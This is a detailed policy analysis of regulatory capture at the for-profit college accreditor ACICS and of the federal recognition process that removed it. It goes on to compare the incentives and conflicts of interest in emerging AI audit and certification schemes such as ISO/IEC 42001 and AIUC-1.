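In November 2015 ProPublica compared accreditors by student outcomes, in an article also available on Truthout as *Who Keeps Billions of Taxpayer Dollars Flowing to For-Profit Colleges?*. At a typical four-year college under ACICS, 35 percent of students graduated, the lowest rate for any accreditor; the national rate was about 59 percent. Students at these colleges typically took on about $26,000 in federal loans. At a typical ACICS school, about 60 percent of borrowers had not paid back any of the principal after three years.

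To get these figures, ProPublica matched accreditation records from September 2015 with the College Scorecard, a federal database whose latest outcomes were from 2013. "Typical" means the median school, so a small college counts as much as a large one. The graduation rate is the share of first-time, full-time students who finished within six years, so it leaves out part-time and transfer students. ProPublica also excluded schools on probation or under other sanctions, because it wanted to see what each accreditor let pass. This method reasonably favors accreditors that had put their worst colleges on probation, but it means the figure does not describe all of ACICS's students. The comparison with the national rate is also a little unfair, since the national rate includes selective universities. Among accreditors of career colleges, the next lowest graduation rate was 16 percentage points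 higher than ACICS's.

The figures on defaults and debt come from Miller's 2015 study. He used federal records to find the accreditor that gave each college access to student aid, then matched the colleges with data on loans and completion. He measured completion as the number of degrees and certificates awarded per 100 full-time students, counting each part-time student as a fraction of a full-time one. A college where everyone finished on time would score 25 if it offered four-year degrees and 50 if it offered two-year degrees.

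| | ACICS | ACCSC | All regional accreditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Borrowers who defaulted within three years** | 21% | 19% | 12% |
| **Undergraduates with federal loans** | 73% | 65% | 39% |
| **Average loan for one year** | $7,960 | $7,338 | $6,856 |
| **Degrees and certificates per 100 students** | 37 | 45 | 23 |
| **Share of awards that were certificates** | 51% | 80% | 16% |

ACICS's default rate, the figure critics quoted most, was close to its rivals' rates. The five national accreditors in the study ranged from 17 to 21 percent. ACICS stands out more for how many of its students borrowed and how much they borrowed. Its completion figure was low partly because its courses were longer. About half of the awards at its colleges were degrees, while ACCSC's colleges awarded mostly short certificates. Every branch in the data is also counted under the accreditor of its main campus, which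 makes the results less precise for chains with several accreditors.

ACICS defended its schools' outcomes by saying that they enrolled poorer students. Anthony Bieda, its vice-president for external affairs, told ProPublica that economic circumstances predict default better than college quality does. At a typical ACICS school, 75 percent of students received Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students. In Miller's data, the share was 62 percent for all national accreditors and 38 percent for regional ones. Miller replied that research finds that completing a degree is the strongest predictor of whether a borrower defaults. But poverty also makes it harder to finish, which weakens this reply. Neither analysis adjusted its figures for students' backgrounds, so ACICS's defense largely undercuts the student outcomes as evidence of capture. The outcomes are better evidence of what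 was at stake, since more than 73,000 of the roughly 346,000 people who left ACICS colleges and began repaying loans in 2011 defaulted.

### Whether other accreditors were any stricter

ACICS could also point out that accreditors rarely expelled colleges. GAO's *Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (2014) found that accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions to 621 schools, about 8 percent of their members, between October 2009 and March 2014. They put 328 schools on probation and ended the accreditation of 66, less than 1 percent of members. Regional and national accreditors each sanctioned about 8 percent of their schools.

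GAO then examined whether accreditors acted more often against weak schools. It combined measures such as default, graduation and dropout rates into one score and compared the weakest quarter of schools with the strongest. Overall, accreditors were no more likely to terminate the accreditation of weak schools or put them on probation than they were for strong schools. Regional accreditors did act more often against schools with weak outcomes, but national accreditors did not. Both acted more often against schools in poor financial health. When GAO analyzed each outcome separately, controlling for students' income, race and age did not change the results.

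It is odd that national accreditors' sanctions did not follow student outcomes, because national accreditors were the ones with numerical targets for them. GAO offered some innocent explanations. Federal graduation rates leave out many students, accreditors may look at results that the government does not collect, and some prefer to help a weak school improve before punishing it. A school's finances are also easier to measure than its teaching. But regional accreditors worked with the same imperfect data, and their sanctions still followed outcomes. The study pooled eight national accreditors, so it cannot show whether ACICS was worse than the other seven.

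A later study, *Bobbing for Bad Apples* (Klasik and Hutt, 2018), found evidence more favorable to accreditors in general. It used a fuller set of sanctions from 2011 to 2015 and looked only at colleges that grant degrees. In the federal data, four-year colleges that lost their accreditation had an average graduation rate of 37 percent, and those on probation 31 percent, compared with 48 percent for colleges in good standing. The sanctioned colleges' rates were also 12 to 13 percentage points below what a statistical model predicted from their type, their size and their students' income and race. Among two-year colleges, the sanctioned ones had higher raw graduation rates than those in good standing, perhaps because the federal figures count students who transfer as dropouts.

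Klasik and Hutt also found about 151 four-year colleges in good standing with lower graduation rates than the worst college to lose its accreditation. Accreditors seem to have usually had good grounds for punishing a four-year college, but they left many similar ones alone. Because this reluctance to punish was general, it cannot show that ACICS in particular was captured, and it could equally mean that many accreditors were.

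### Testing the other explanations

Corinthian falsified its placement rates, so ACICS was to some extent a victim of fraud. It had less excuse in other cases. At the U.S. Department of Education's 2016 hearing, a committee member read out Department staff findings that other authorities had acted at least three times against ACICS colleges over false or low placement rates. According to the findings, ACICS already had "irrefutable evidence" in those cases, often from its own inspection teams, but left the colleges accredited.

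Sally Morgan, a Department lawyer, said that Wisconsin's licensing agency repeatedly found one school's placement figures unreliable and sent ACICS copies of its letters, but ACICS did nothing. She also said that ACICS's own visitors to the Michigan Jewish Institute could not make sense of the transcripts or work out who the staff were, yet ACICS told the Department that everything was fine. The Department had renewed ACICS's recognition in 2013, so it had some reason to shift the blame. But the accusations concern letters and reports in ACICS's own files, so it is hard to attribute ACICS's conduct to deception by the colleges.

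Lack of legal power is a better excuse, but only a partial one. As a private body, ACICS could not subpoena records or question witnesses under oath. Klasik and Hutt add that accreditors hesitate to issue even minor sanctions because colleges may sue. But an accreditor can demand records as a condition of approval, and a college that refuses risks its access to federal aid. ACCSC, which had no more legal power than ACICS, used this leverage to make Corinthian obtain independent checks of its placements.

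A shortage of staff also does not fully explain why ACICS's checks missed so much. In 2014 it accredited Computer Systems Institute, a school in Illinois and Massachusetts. The Department later found that the school had reported 42 graduates of a health care course as working for companies that did not exist. Miller reports that ACICS had tried to verify 15 of the course's 255 placements and noticed nothing wrong. If the 42 were among the 255, a random sample of 15 would have included at least one of them about 94 percent of the time. Either the sample was not random or nobody followed up when an employer could not be found. More staff might not have fixed either problem.

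ACICS measured outcomes, not only process. It required colleges to place at least 60 percent of graduates in jobs and to retain at least 60 percent of students, and Gray confirmed to Warren that its criteria also covered lying to students. So the standards applied to what went wrong at Corinthian, but they were low. ACCSC required a placement rate of 68 percent, and three other national accreditors required 70. Of the seven accreditors that Miller compared, only the distance-education accreditor had weaker outcome standards than ACICS. Since the council set ACICS's standards, their weakness may result from the industry's influence.

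Sincere agreement with the colleges is the hardest explanation to rule out. The Center for American Progress has noted that accreditors generally say their historic role is to help colleges improve, and a person who believes this will be slow to punish them. Gray also had a reasonable basis for telling senators that investigations without outcomes were not evidence. Prosecutors' allegations can be wrong, and a college that loses accreditation because of them may close before anyone finds out.

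But ACICS did not apply this caution evenly. It should have doubted the colleges' figures at least as much as the prosecutors' claims. Department staff found that it gave no weight to evidence of misconduct unless a court had reached a final judgment. Yet it accepted colleges' favourable reports on much weaker evidence. During a 2014 visit to Westwood's campus in Anaheim, California, its team checked job placements by making 18 telephone calls, which reached eight people, for courses that seem to have had several hundred students.

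### How the industry's influence worked

The most direct evidence of influence is that ACICS designed its placement checks with a working group of 11 institutions. Miller found that seven of them, including Corinthian, ITT and Westwood, had faced legal trouble over job-placement figures, although none had admitted wrongdoing. Someone from Corinthian also helped present the new process. Recusal could not have prevented this, because a commissioner steps aside from a decision about one school, and the group was writing rules for all of them. It is sensible to involve experienced colleges in designing a workable check, but much harder to defend giving most of the places to companies that had faced legal trouble over their placement figures.

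Some colleges also left stricter accreditors for ACICS. ACCSC's director testified to Congress that when Westwood moved several campuses from ACCSC to ACICS in 2011, it told ACCSC that it could not meet the standards, particularly on student achievement. Kaplan, another chain, moved its nationally accredited campuses to ACICS after ACCSC and another accreditor had sanctioned some of them over student results. ACICS gained fee-paying members each time. These moves fit the definition of auditor shopping, though they don't prove that ACICS kept its standards low to attract such colleges.

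A federal review in 2011 found that ACICS broke the rules for recognition in 12 areas, and several of these problems came up again in 2016. In between, ACICS had promised to verify placement rates regularly. Steve Porcelli of the Department's accreditation staff told the 2016 hearing that this effort had started strongly and then fallen short.

ACICS sometimes acted against the colleges it accredited. In December 2011 it threatened the accreditation of Career Education Corporation, one of its largest chains, but lifted the threat for most campuses four months later. In 2012 it suspended three campuses of American Commercial College. Fortune's *This Watchdog of For-Profit Colleges Is in Danger of Getting Shut Down* (2016) reports that the council eventually acknowledged problems and promised more accurate data and an ethics board. A new rule required commissioners to resign if their own institutions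 came under serious and sustained scrutiny for breaking ACICS's requirements.

ACICS therefore fits the definition of capture better than it fits any of the other explanations, though the evidence that it favored its colleges is stronger than the evidence of why it did. The unanswered letters, the uneven demands for proof and the contrast with ACCSC remain good evidence of favoritism despite ACICS's replies. The graduation and default figures, and the rarity of expulsions, are much weaker evidence. For-profit schools also founded ACCSC and paid its fees, yet it challenged Corinthian when ACICS did not, so these two features cannot by themselves explain what happened at ACICS. The makeup of the council, the working group and the arrival of colleges that stricter accreditors had sanctioned are more specific evidence, and together they make industry influence the most likely cause.

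ACICS's own records, such as its inspection reports on Corinthian and the minutes of the council's decisions, probably contain better evidence. Miller, who wanted the government to remove ACICS, conceded that the public could not tell whether its standards, its enforcement or something else was at fault. He had asked for the Corinthian documents, but ACICS refused to release them even after Corinthian's bankruptcy trustee gave permission.

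## Why removing a failing accreditor took years

The Department of Education ordered ACICS to fix a long list of problems in 2011. It withdrew ACICS's recognition in 2016, restored it in 2018 and withdrew it for good in August 2022. ACICS colleges could keep enrolling students with federal loans throughout, because a college keeps its access to aid for up to 18 months after its accreditor loses recognition.

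### How recognition works

An accreditor must apply for recognition at least every five years. The U.S. Department of Education's accreditation staff first check the application against more than 90 criteria, according to the Department's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Department’s Recognition for Accrediting Agencies*. A new accreditor must document that it meets all of them. An accreditor seeking renewal may need to document as few as 22, and for the rest it can attest that it has changed nothing that would break the rules, according to the Department's Office of Inspector General in *The Department’s Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021). The staff send the accreditor a draft report, give it at least 30 days to reply, and then write a final report with a recommendation.

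Next, the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) holds a public meeting and makes its own recommendation. The Department, the House and the Senate each appoint six of its 18 members. Neither recommendation is binding. A senior Department official decides within 90 days, using only the written record, and can renew recognition, demand proof of compliance within a year, limit what the accreditor may do, or end recognition.

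An accreditor has 30 days to appeal an unfavorable decision to the Secretary of Education. The appeal suspends the decision, and the Secretary has no deadline for ruling on the appeal. After the Secretary rules, the accreditor can sue, but a lawsuit doesn't suspend the decision unless a judge orders it.

### The failed attempt of 2016

ACICS had been federally recognized since 1956. After NACIQI reviewed it in June 2011, the Department let it keep its recognition but gave it 12 months to report on 14 criteria (another account puts the number of problem areas at 12). In June 2013 the Department accepted the report as proof of full compliance and renewed ACICS's recognition for three years. The Department can open a review at any time, but the next full review came only when that term ran out, after Corinthian had gone bankrupt.

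ACICS applied for renewal in January 2016. *Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools v. DeVos* (Walton, 2018), the federal court opinion that later undid the Department's decision, recounts what followed. In March the Under Secretary's office sent ACICS more questions, many of them about Corinthian, ITT and the Michigan Jewish Institute. ACICS asked for more time. The Department gave it until 16 May to answer the longer set of questions, admitted that staff could not analyse the answers before NACIQI's June meeting, and told ACICS to be ready to come back in the fall.

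ACICS sent about 36,000 pages on a thumb drive. Herman Bounds, who directed the accreditation staff, had told it to leave them out of its petition because the U.S. Department of Education would review them "separately outside of the recognition process". In June he also dropped the plan for a fall meeting. According to a later Department filing, the staff's final report found that ACICS failed to meet at least 21 criteria, and NACIQI voted 10–3 in favor of withdrawing its recognition. The senior official agreed in September, and Secretary John King upheld the decision on 12 December 2016.

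ACICS sued three days later and won in March 2018. The law requires the Secretary to consider all available relevant information, but the Department had not read the 36,000 pages it had requested and called important. Career Education Review's *ACICS Recognition Review Continues to be a Dynamic Process* quotes Judge Walton's conclusion that the Department had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously". He did not decide whether ACICS met the criteria, and sent the case back to the new Secretary, Betsy DeVos. Cooley's *ACICS recognition reinstated* (2018) reports that on 3 April she restored recognition while she reconsidered, backdating it to the day King had ended it.

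The Department was largely to blame for this defeat. The inspector general found that officials in the Under Secretary's office pressed ahead after staff warned them there would not be enough time to read the material. The officials may have been concerned about timing, because a fall meeting, followed by a decision and an appeal, could easily have run past the end of President Obama's term and left the case to his successor's Secretary, who ended up with it anyway.

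### Restoration and final withdrawal

A new senior official in DeVos's Department re-examined the 21 criteria, this time with the neglected pages and newer material from ACICS, and DeVos reviewed the result. The Department did not restart the whole process, and the accreditation staff and NACIQI took no part in the new review. The inspector general concluded that the court's order allowed this approach, and that the evidence the official cited supported the findings on all six criteria in its sample. That endorsement is limited because the inspector general did not test the other 15 criteria. The official also had to correct a passage about letters of support from other accreditors.

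In 2020 ACICS faced press reports about Reagan National University, a college it had accredited. The U.S. Department of Education's *ACICS Documents* lists a separate staff report on "RNU" for NACIQI's March 2021 meeting. Student Defense (2022), a legal advocacy group, was probably referring to this case when it said that ACICS had "accredited a school that didn't even exist". If that is accurate, the failure was simpler than anything at Corinthian, because an accreditor can notice that a college has no students without the subpoena it may need to uncover falsified placement records.

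Reagan National was only part of the case against ACICS. The senior official based the June 2021 termination letter on four concurrent inquiries, according to the U.S. Department of Education (2021). ACICS appealed, alleging procedural defects and "prejudicial politicization", as Career Education Review's *ACICS Files Appeal to the Secretary of Education* reports. The Secretary had recused himself, so the appeal went to his deputy, Cindy Marten, who rejected it on 19 August 2022.

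| | 2016 | 2018 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accreditation staff** | Recommended withdrawal | No review | Recommended withdrawal |
| **NACIQI** | Recommended withdrawal | No review | Recommended withdrawal |
| **Senior official** | Withdrew recognition | Sided with ACICS | Withdrew recognition |
| **Secretary or deputy** | Upheld the withdrawal | Restored recognition | Upheld the withdrawal |
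| **Length of the appeal stage** | Under 3 months | No appeal | Over 14 months |

### Where the years went

People said at the time that removing ACICS was difficult because too many colleges and students depended on it. In June 2016 Ben Miller, whose studies had done much to discredit ACICS, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune that only fear of it "being too big to fail" was saving it. The same dependence limited ACICS's own power over colleges. When it tried to revoke the accreditation of Bristol University in California in March 2016, a federal judge stopped it because the school would have had to close.

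But the Department withdrew recognition within months of Miller's remark, when ACICS still had more than 900 schools and branches. In 2022, when ACICS had only 44 colleges left, the appeal stage took more than five times as long as it had in 2016. Dependence may explain why officials were lenient in 2011 and 2013, though that is a guess, but it can't explain much of the delay after 2016.

The range of sanctions mattered more in the early years. The Department could bar an accreditor from approving new colleges, among other intermediate sanctions, but its guidance on recognition describes such limits as uncommon and a compliance report as the usual response. An accreditor therefore generally faced either more paperwork or the loss of its recognition. In June 2016 ACICS itself promised to approve no new schools until its work improved, a limit the Department could have imposed five years earlier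 without harming enrolled students.

Less visible procedural delays also helped ACICS, regardless of the strength of its case. Staff sent out draft analyses in summer 2020, but the Department postponed the cases to March 2021. ACICS then kept its recognition for another 14 months by appealing. After a year, Student Defense (2022) publicly complained that the Department had still not ruled.

The longest stretch, just over three years, ran from DeVos's restoration of recognition in April 2018 to the second termination decision in June 2021. A Democratic administration withdrew recognition, a Republican one restored it and another Democratic one withdrew it again, but party politics does not fully explain these changes. The staff and NACIQI recommended withdrawal both times they were asked, and the staff had begun the analyses behind the second attempt while DeVos was still in office.

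The inspector general identified a weakness that helps explain the reversals. The regulations list what an accreditor must do but generally don't specify how much evidence is enough to prove it has done so, and the Department's guidelines didn't either. Two officials could therefore read similar files and reach opposite conclusions, each with evidence to cite. The inspector general recommended clearer guidance on evidence and, wherever possible, more than one layer of expert review, which the 2018 review had lacked. A change of administration could affect the ACICS case so much because the court had reopened it, the criteria left room for judgement, and the people most familiar with the file had no say.

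### What happened to the colleges

King's decision gave ACICS colleges until 12 June 2018 to find another accreditor. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Dept of Education restores recognition status of college accrediting organization* (2018) notes that the colleges' agreements with the Department also required them to have applied to one by then. DeVos restored ACICS's recognition ten weeks before the deadline, but many colleges had already left it. ACICS accredited 245 institutions in mid-2016 and 97 by November 2018. Those 97 still received $930 million in federal student aid in the 2017–18 award year.

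Membership kept falling while ACICS held its recognition. In September 2022, ACICS (2022) announced that it would dissolve and would not challenge Marten's decision, though it maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the criteria. It had 44 institutions left, with 67 campuses, about two-thirds of which took part in federal aid.

Those colleges had until February 2024. Before accepting a college, a new accreditor had to review it in full against the accreditor's own standards. The Department would also refuse to approve a switch by a college that had been on probation or under an order to show cause in the previous two years. According to Ferguson, who covers student aid policy for a trade association, the Department imposed extra monitoring and other conditions on colleges that wanted to keep offering aid in the meantime.

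Neither the Department nor ACICS seems to have published a count of how many colleges found a new accreditor and how many closed. The fall from 245 to 97 includes both groups, and ITT, which had well over a hundred campuses, is among the closures. Without separate counts, nobody can say how many students the withdrawal of recognition displaced, or how many weak colleges continued under another accreditor. The figures do show that about four-fifths of the institutions had left ACICS before the Department's final decision.

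### Easier entry for new accreditors

Since 2025 federal policy has focused on letting in new accreditors. On 23 April 2025 President Trump directed the Department by executive order to resume recognising new accreditors and to make it easier for colleges to switch. The main obstacle for new accreditors was a rule that they must have worked for two years before seeking recognition. This is hard because approval from an unrecognised accreditor does not give a college access to aid, so colleges have little reason to pay for it.

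The Department loosened the rule in stages. In an interpretive rule in February 2026, it clarified when the two years began and promised to check basic eligibility within 60 days and complete a full review within six to 12 months, according to The EDU Ledger's *US Education Department Moves to Open Accreditation Market to New Competitors*. It also set aside nearly $15 million to support emerging accreditors and colleges changing accreditor. It then convened a committee of outside negotiators, who agreed in May on a text that abolished the two-year rule. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the Department issued the final version on 29 October with "no substantive changes" to its August draft. From 1 July 2027 an accreditor can seek recognition once it has standards, procedures and at least one application from a college or programme.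 Under the negotiators' text, it must have accredited at least one college or programme before the Department grants recognition.

Supporters see the established accreditors as a closed club. Nicholas Kent, the Department's top higher education official, said these accreditors had "effectively served as a cartel to protect their interests" (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). Beltramini (2026), writing for the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, calls accreditation a "closed loop" in which six old accreditors control more than $100 billion a year in student aid. There is some truth to this, since members of the old accreditors judge one another, colleges rarely switch, and very few new accreditors have appeared.

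Dozens of higher education groups replied that the rule would lower the standards for new accreditors and undermine peer review. Many critics also expect political control, since accreditors will have to consider intellectual diversity and cannot enforce diversity requirements that the administration considers illegal. The Department answered more than 7,000 comments in just over a month.

The August draft of the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026) denies that competition will cause a race to the bottom, because every accreditor must still meet the federal requirements. Those requirements are a weak guarantee, since ACICS passed the Department's reviews under them in 2013 and 2018. The Department also concedes that evidence on what happens when colleges change accreditors is limited, and relies instead on economic theory, including a model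 by Alessandro Lizzeri in which competing certifiers reveal more about quality than a monopolist does. Competition could have that effect if colleges wanted a more revealing assessment, but a college that needs accreditation mainly for access to student aid may prefer a more lenient accreditor, as Westwood's move from ACCSC to ACICS suggests. The Department's 2019 budget forecast allowed for the possibility that weak colleges would find "more lenient accrediting agencies", though the Department adds that few colleges of any kind have switched since.

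Some people hoping to run new accreditors have worked in this system before. New America's *Meet the Would-Be Accreditors Tied to Predatory For-Profit Colleges* (2025) profiles three organisations. A podcast in December 2024 named Anthony Bieda, who took over ACICS in April 2016, as co-founder of one of them, the National Association for Academic Excellence. His exact role is unclear, since his LinkedIn profile lists him only as an executive consultant to a new accreditation association. Another plans to accredit short job-training courses, and its board includes a former ACICS employee. The board's chair spent nearly 14 years at the Art Institutes, a for-profit chain that closed in 2023, and has complained of an "overemphasis" on retention and graduation rates. The third, the American Academy for Liberal Education, gave up its recognition in 2010 after the Department found 45 breaches of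 its rules. New America is a critic of the industry, and a person's former employer is weak evidence of how a new body will behave. The third organisation's record is stronger evidence because it concerns the accreditor's own work.

State university systems set up the best-connected new accreditor, the Commission for Public Higher Education, with the backing of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Henderson (2026) reports in *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* that systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states plan to switch to it. Like ACICS, it was created by the colleges it is meant to oversee. Its members have less to gain than ACICS's did from enrolling students who will fail, since states pay part of their costs, but they answer to the same state governments that promoted the accreditor. A representative of the commission sat on the committee that negotiated the new entry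 rules, in a seat reserved for accreditors not yet recognized. The head of ACCSC also sat on the committee, where a single dissent would have blocked consensus.

The Department argues that competition will make bad accreditors easier to remove. An official told the negotiators that if colleges have somewhere else to go, "any hesitation to derecognize agencies disappears". The ACICS case supports this in part, because most of its colleges left and some must have found other accreditors. But hesitation caused little of the delay after 2016 compared with the court defeat, the restoration of ACICS's recognition and the slow appeal. The draft changed only cross-references in the sections that govern the senior official's decision and the appeal. An accreditor that loses recognition under the new rule can still suspend the decision by appealing, and the Secretary will still have no deadline for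 ruling on the appeal.

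## Who writes AI audit standards and who issues the certificates

A college needs a recognised accreditor to access federal aid, but an AI company can choose among several kinds of outside examination: a certificate for how it manages AI, a certificate for a single product, or a published assessment of what its models can do. Different organisations set the terms of each, and most have worked on AI for only a few years. To judge each organisation's risk of capture, it helps to know who founded, governs and pays it, what it examines, and whether it also sells something that depends on the company passing.

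### The international standard for managing AI

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in late 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk reviews and records an organisation uses to control its AI. *Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026) traces the standard to a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Contributors take part in such committees through national bodies, so no one participant controls the text. When NIST, the US government's standards institute, began drafting a separate standard on AI testing to hand over to this process, it expected to have no more influence on the result than a typical contributor.

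Certifiers issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies examine the certifiers. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, received the first American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba, another certifier, dates that accreditation to September 2024 and its own to May 2025. More certifiers have been accredited since, including the accounting firm Aprio in July 2026, according to O'Bannon (2026), *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

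In July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, set requirements for certifiers. In announcing it, BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, and many of them were AI developers. The standard covers conflicts of interest, liability, financing and auditors' competence, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Its most useful rule bars certifiers from consulting on AI management systems, according to NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board. This stops a firm from designing a company's system and then certifying its own work. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for AIMS* (2026), the board's rules for accrediting certifiers, also refers to the standard.

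These arrangements separate writing the standard from applying it, whereas ACICS did both. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier cannot rewrite the standard, but it can apply the standard laxly, and the company it examines still chooses and pays the certifier.

BSI comes closest to both writing the standards and issuing the certificates. It convened the British experts who worked on ISO/IEC 42006, and it sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, with KPMG Australia among its customers. Experts from other countries reduced its influence on the text, and BSI is accredited by three bodies, in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. Still, an established certifier has a commercial reason to want rules that newcomers find hard to meet, so BSI has an interest in warning about a "wild west", even if the warning is correct.

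### What a management-system certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company's system for managing AI conforms to the standard, but it shows a buyer almost nothing about how any particular model behaves. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of a company with excellent governance documents that still deploys a biased hiring model. An audit of the management system would not catch the bias, because the auditor checks whether the company assesses its risks and keeps records but does not run the model on job applications.

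Regional college accreditors that checked procedures rather than results had much the same problem. The certificate still has some value, because a company with a working procedure for reviewing models before release will probably catch more problems than one where nobody is responsible for the review. But a frontier AI developer could earn the certificate honestly and still release a model that helps people break into computer networks.

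Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits algorithms, argues that accountants have already worked out how to run an independent examination. His model is ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. Under it, an auditor must be independent of the company and judge its claims against criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A claim that a system selects men and women at rates within a stated margin of each other could pass this test, but a claim that the system is fair fails because nobody has said what would count as unfair.

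The European Union has tried this approach on a large scale. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000. Brown reports that the big accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform followed its stated policies, but were not ready to judge how the recommendation and moderation algorithms behaved. Hardly any criteria existed for judging this, so each firm had to develop its own. Brown's firm, BABL AI, had lobbied for this method, which is a reason to discount his praise for it. His account of the trouble with auditing algorithms is more credible because it describes a weakness in the kind of work his firm sells.

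Where no accepted criteria exist, whoever writes them first has a great deal of influence over what counts as a pass.

### AIUC-1, a standard written by an insurance company

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote one of the first sets of criteria for AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). The investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been an early Anthropic employee. His co-founders were Rajiv Dattani, who had worked in insurance consulting and then as chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Brandon Wang, who had founded a consumer underwriting business.

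The company's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Zeltser explains how a company gets certified in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The applicant first decides which agent to submit, and has a lot of freedom because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". It then chooses an auditor accredited by AIUC. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs technical tests that try to make the agent fail. AIUC issues the certificate, which also allows the applicant to buy insurance from AIUC. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

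The tests involve much more than checking paperwork. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent, which gathers knowledge from across an organisation, had undergone more than 900 tests, including attempts to slip it malicious instructions and make it state falsehoods. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. However, Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society. A certificate covers only the version, tools and data that the company submitted.

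In ISO and IEC terms, AIUC is the standard-setter, the accreditation body and the certifier, and it also does part of the audit. An outside accreditation body oversees ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, but AIUC-1 relies on AIUC's own authority. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that having one company in these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

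Other firms check part of the work. Schellman was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, and Sensiba and BSI now also offer AIUC-1 audits. But these firms compete for repeat business from the companies they examine. Schellman says the software company UiPath chose it partly because of their long relationship, which already included several other certifications. A familiar auditor needs less time to understand a client's systems but also has more income to lose by failing the client, though this doesn't show that Schellman was lenient with UiPath.

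AIUC also consults a group of security chiefs from large companies, which had more than 60 members when Schellman signed up and more than 250 by August 2026. The group has one important advantage over the ACICS arrangement: many of its members' companies buy AI agents and would be hurt by a worthless certificate, whereas most ACICS commissioners ran schools of the kind they were judging. But the group also includes a certificate holder, KPMG, which announced its certificate and its entry into the group on the same day. Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with the firm. If that comes to include audits, KPMG would advise on the standard, hold a certificate under it and examine other companies against it.

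On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with AIUC. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an AICPA-governed examination of a service company's general controls. The offering is still in pilot, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

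The AICPA has experience with professional rules on independence and evidence, which a young company lacks. But the people who sell audits are its members, so it is not independent of them. Zeltser thinks auditors' promises of "fast and easy" examinations have damaged the credibility of SOC 2.

### Whether insurance makes AIUC strict

AIUC's founders reply that they lose money when they make mistakes, because if AIUC certifies and insures a dangerous agent, the resulting claims reduce its profits. The summary of a podcast episode called *AIUC-1*, with Dattani and a guest from Schellman, describes this as the tester having "skin in the game". ACICS had no comparable financial stake. When a student defaulted on a loan, the student and the taxpayer bore the loss, and ACICS kept its fees. The credit rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated either.

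The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would pay itself. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that, according to the company, its policies cover up to $50 million and are backed by other insurers. In Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, about a voice-AI company that earned the certificate, Kvist says "leading insurers" offer the coverage. An insurance seller can work this way without taking on much risk. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* describes one of AIUC's competitors, Armilla AI, as a "managing general agent" and Lloyd's coverholder. Such firms arrange policies on behalf of insurers, which generally put up the capital and pay the claims.

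A hypothetical example shows why the certifier's share of losses matters. Suppose a doubtful applicant would bring in $200,000 in fees and commission and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million claim. The expected claim is $500,000, so a certifier that paid the whole loss would do better to turn the applicant away. If it paid only a tenth, its expected cost would be $50,000, and it could expect to make $150,000 by accepting the applicant. The insurers behind the policy would then have the stronger reason to be careful, and they could press for stricter tests or stop offering cover. That safeguard works only if the insurers look closely at AIUC's testing.

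Even an insurer that bears the whole loss has more reason to assess risk accurately than to set strict standards, because it can accept a risky customer at a higher price. Goldman reports that AIUC's premiums are meant to reflect how safe each system is, but someone who sees only the certificate doesn't know the premium. Insurance also gives the insurer a reason to care only about the losses it covers. Goldman's examples are leaked customer data and an agent that invents company policy or gives wrong tax information, where a customer can show the damage and claim for it. The insurer would lose much less than the public from a harm far above $50 million, or from one that falls on strangers who can't trace it to the agent. Frontier AI poses more of these risks than a sales agent does.

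Kvist notes that Underwriters Laboratories grew out of the insurance industry and that car insurers built crash-test standards. These are good precedents for insurers paying for honest tests, but they are weaker support for having a single company write the standard, grant the certificate and sell the policy. Comparing claims against certified agents with claims against similar uncertified agents would provide much better evidence, but a scheme launched in 2025 has had little time to build a claims record.

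### Evaluators that issue no certificates

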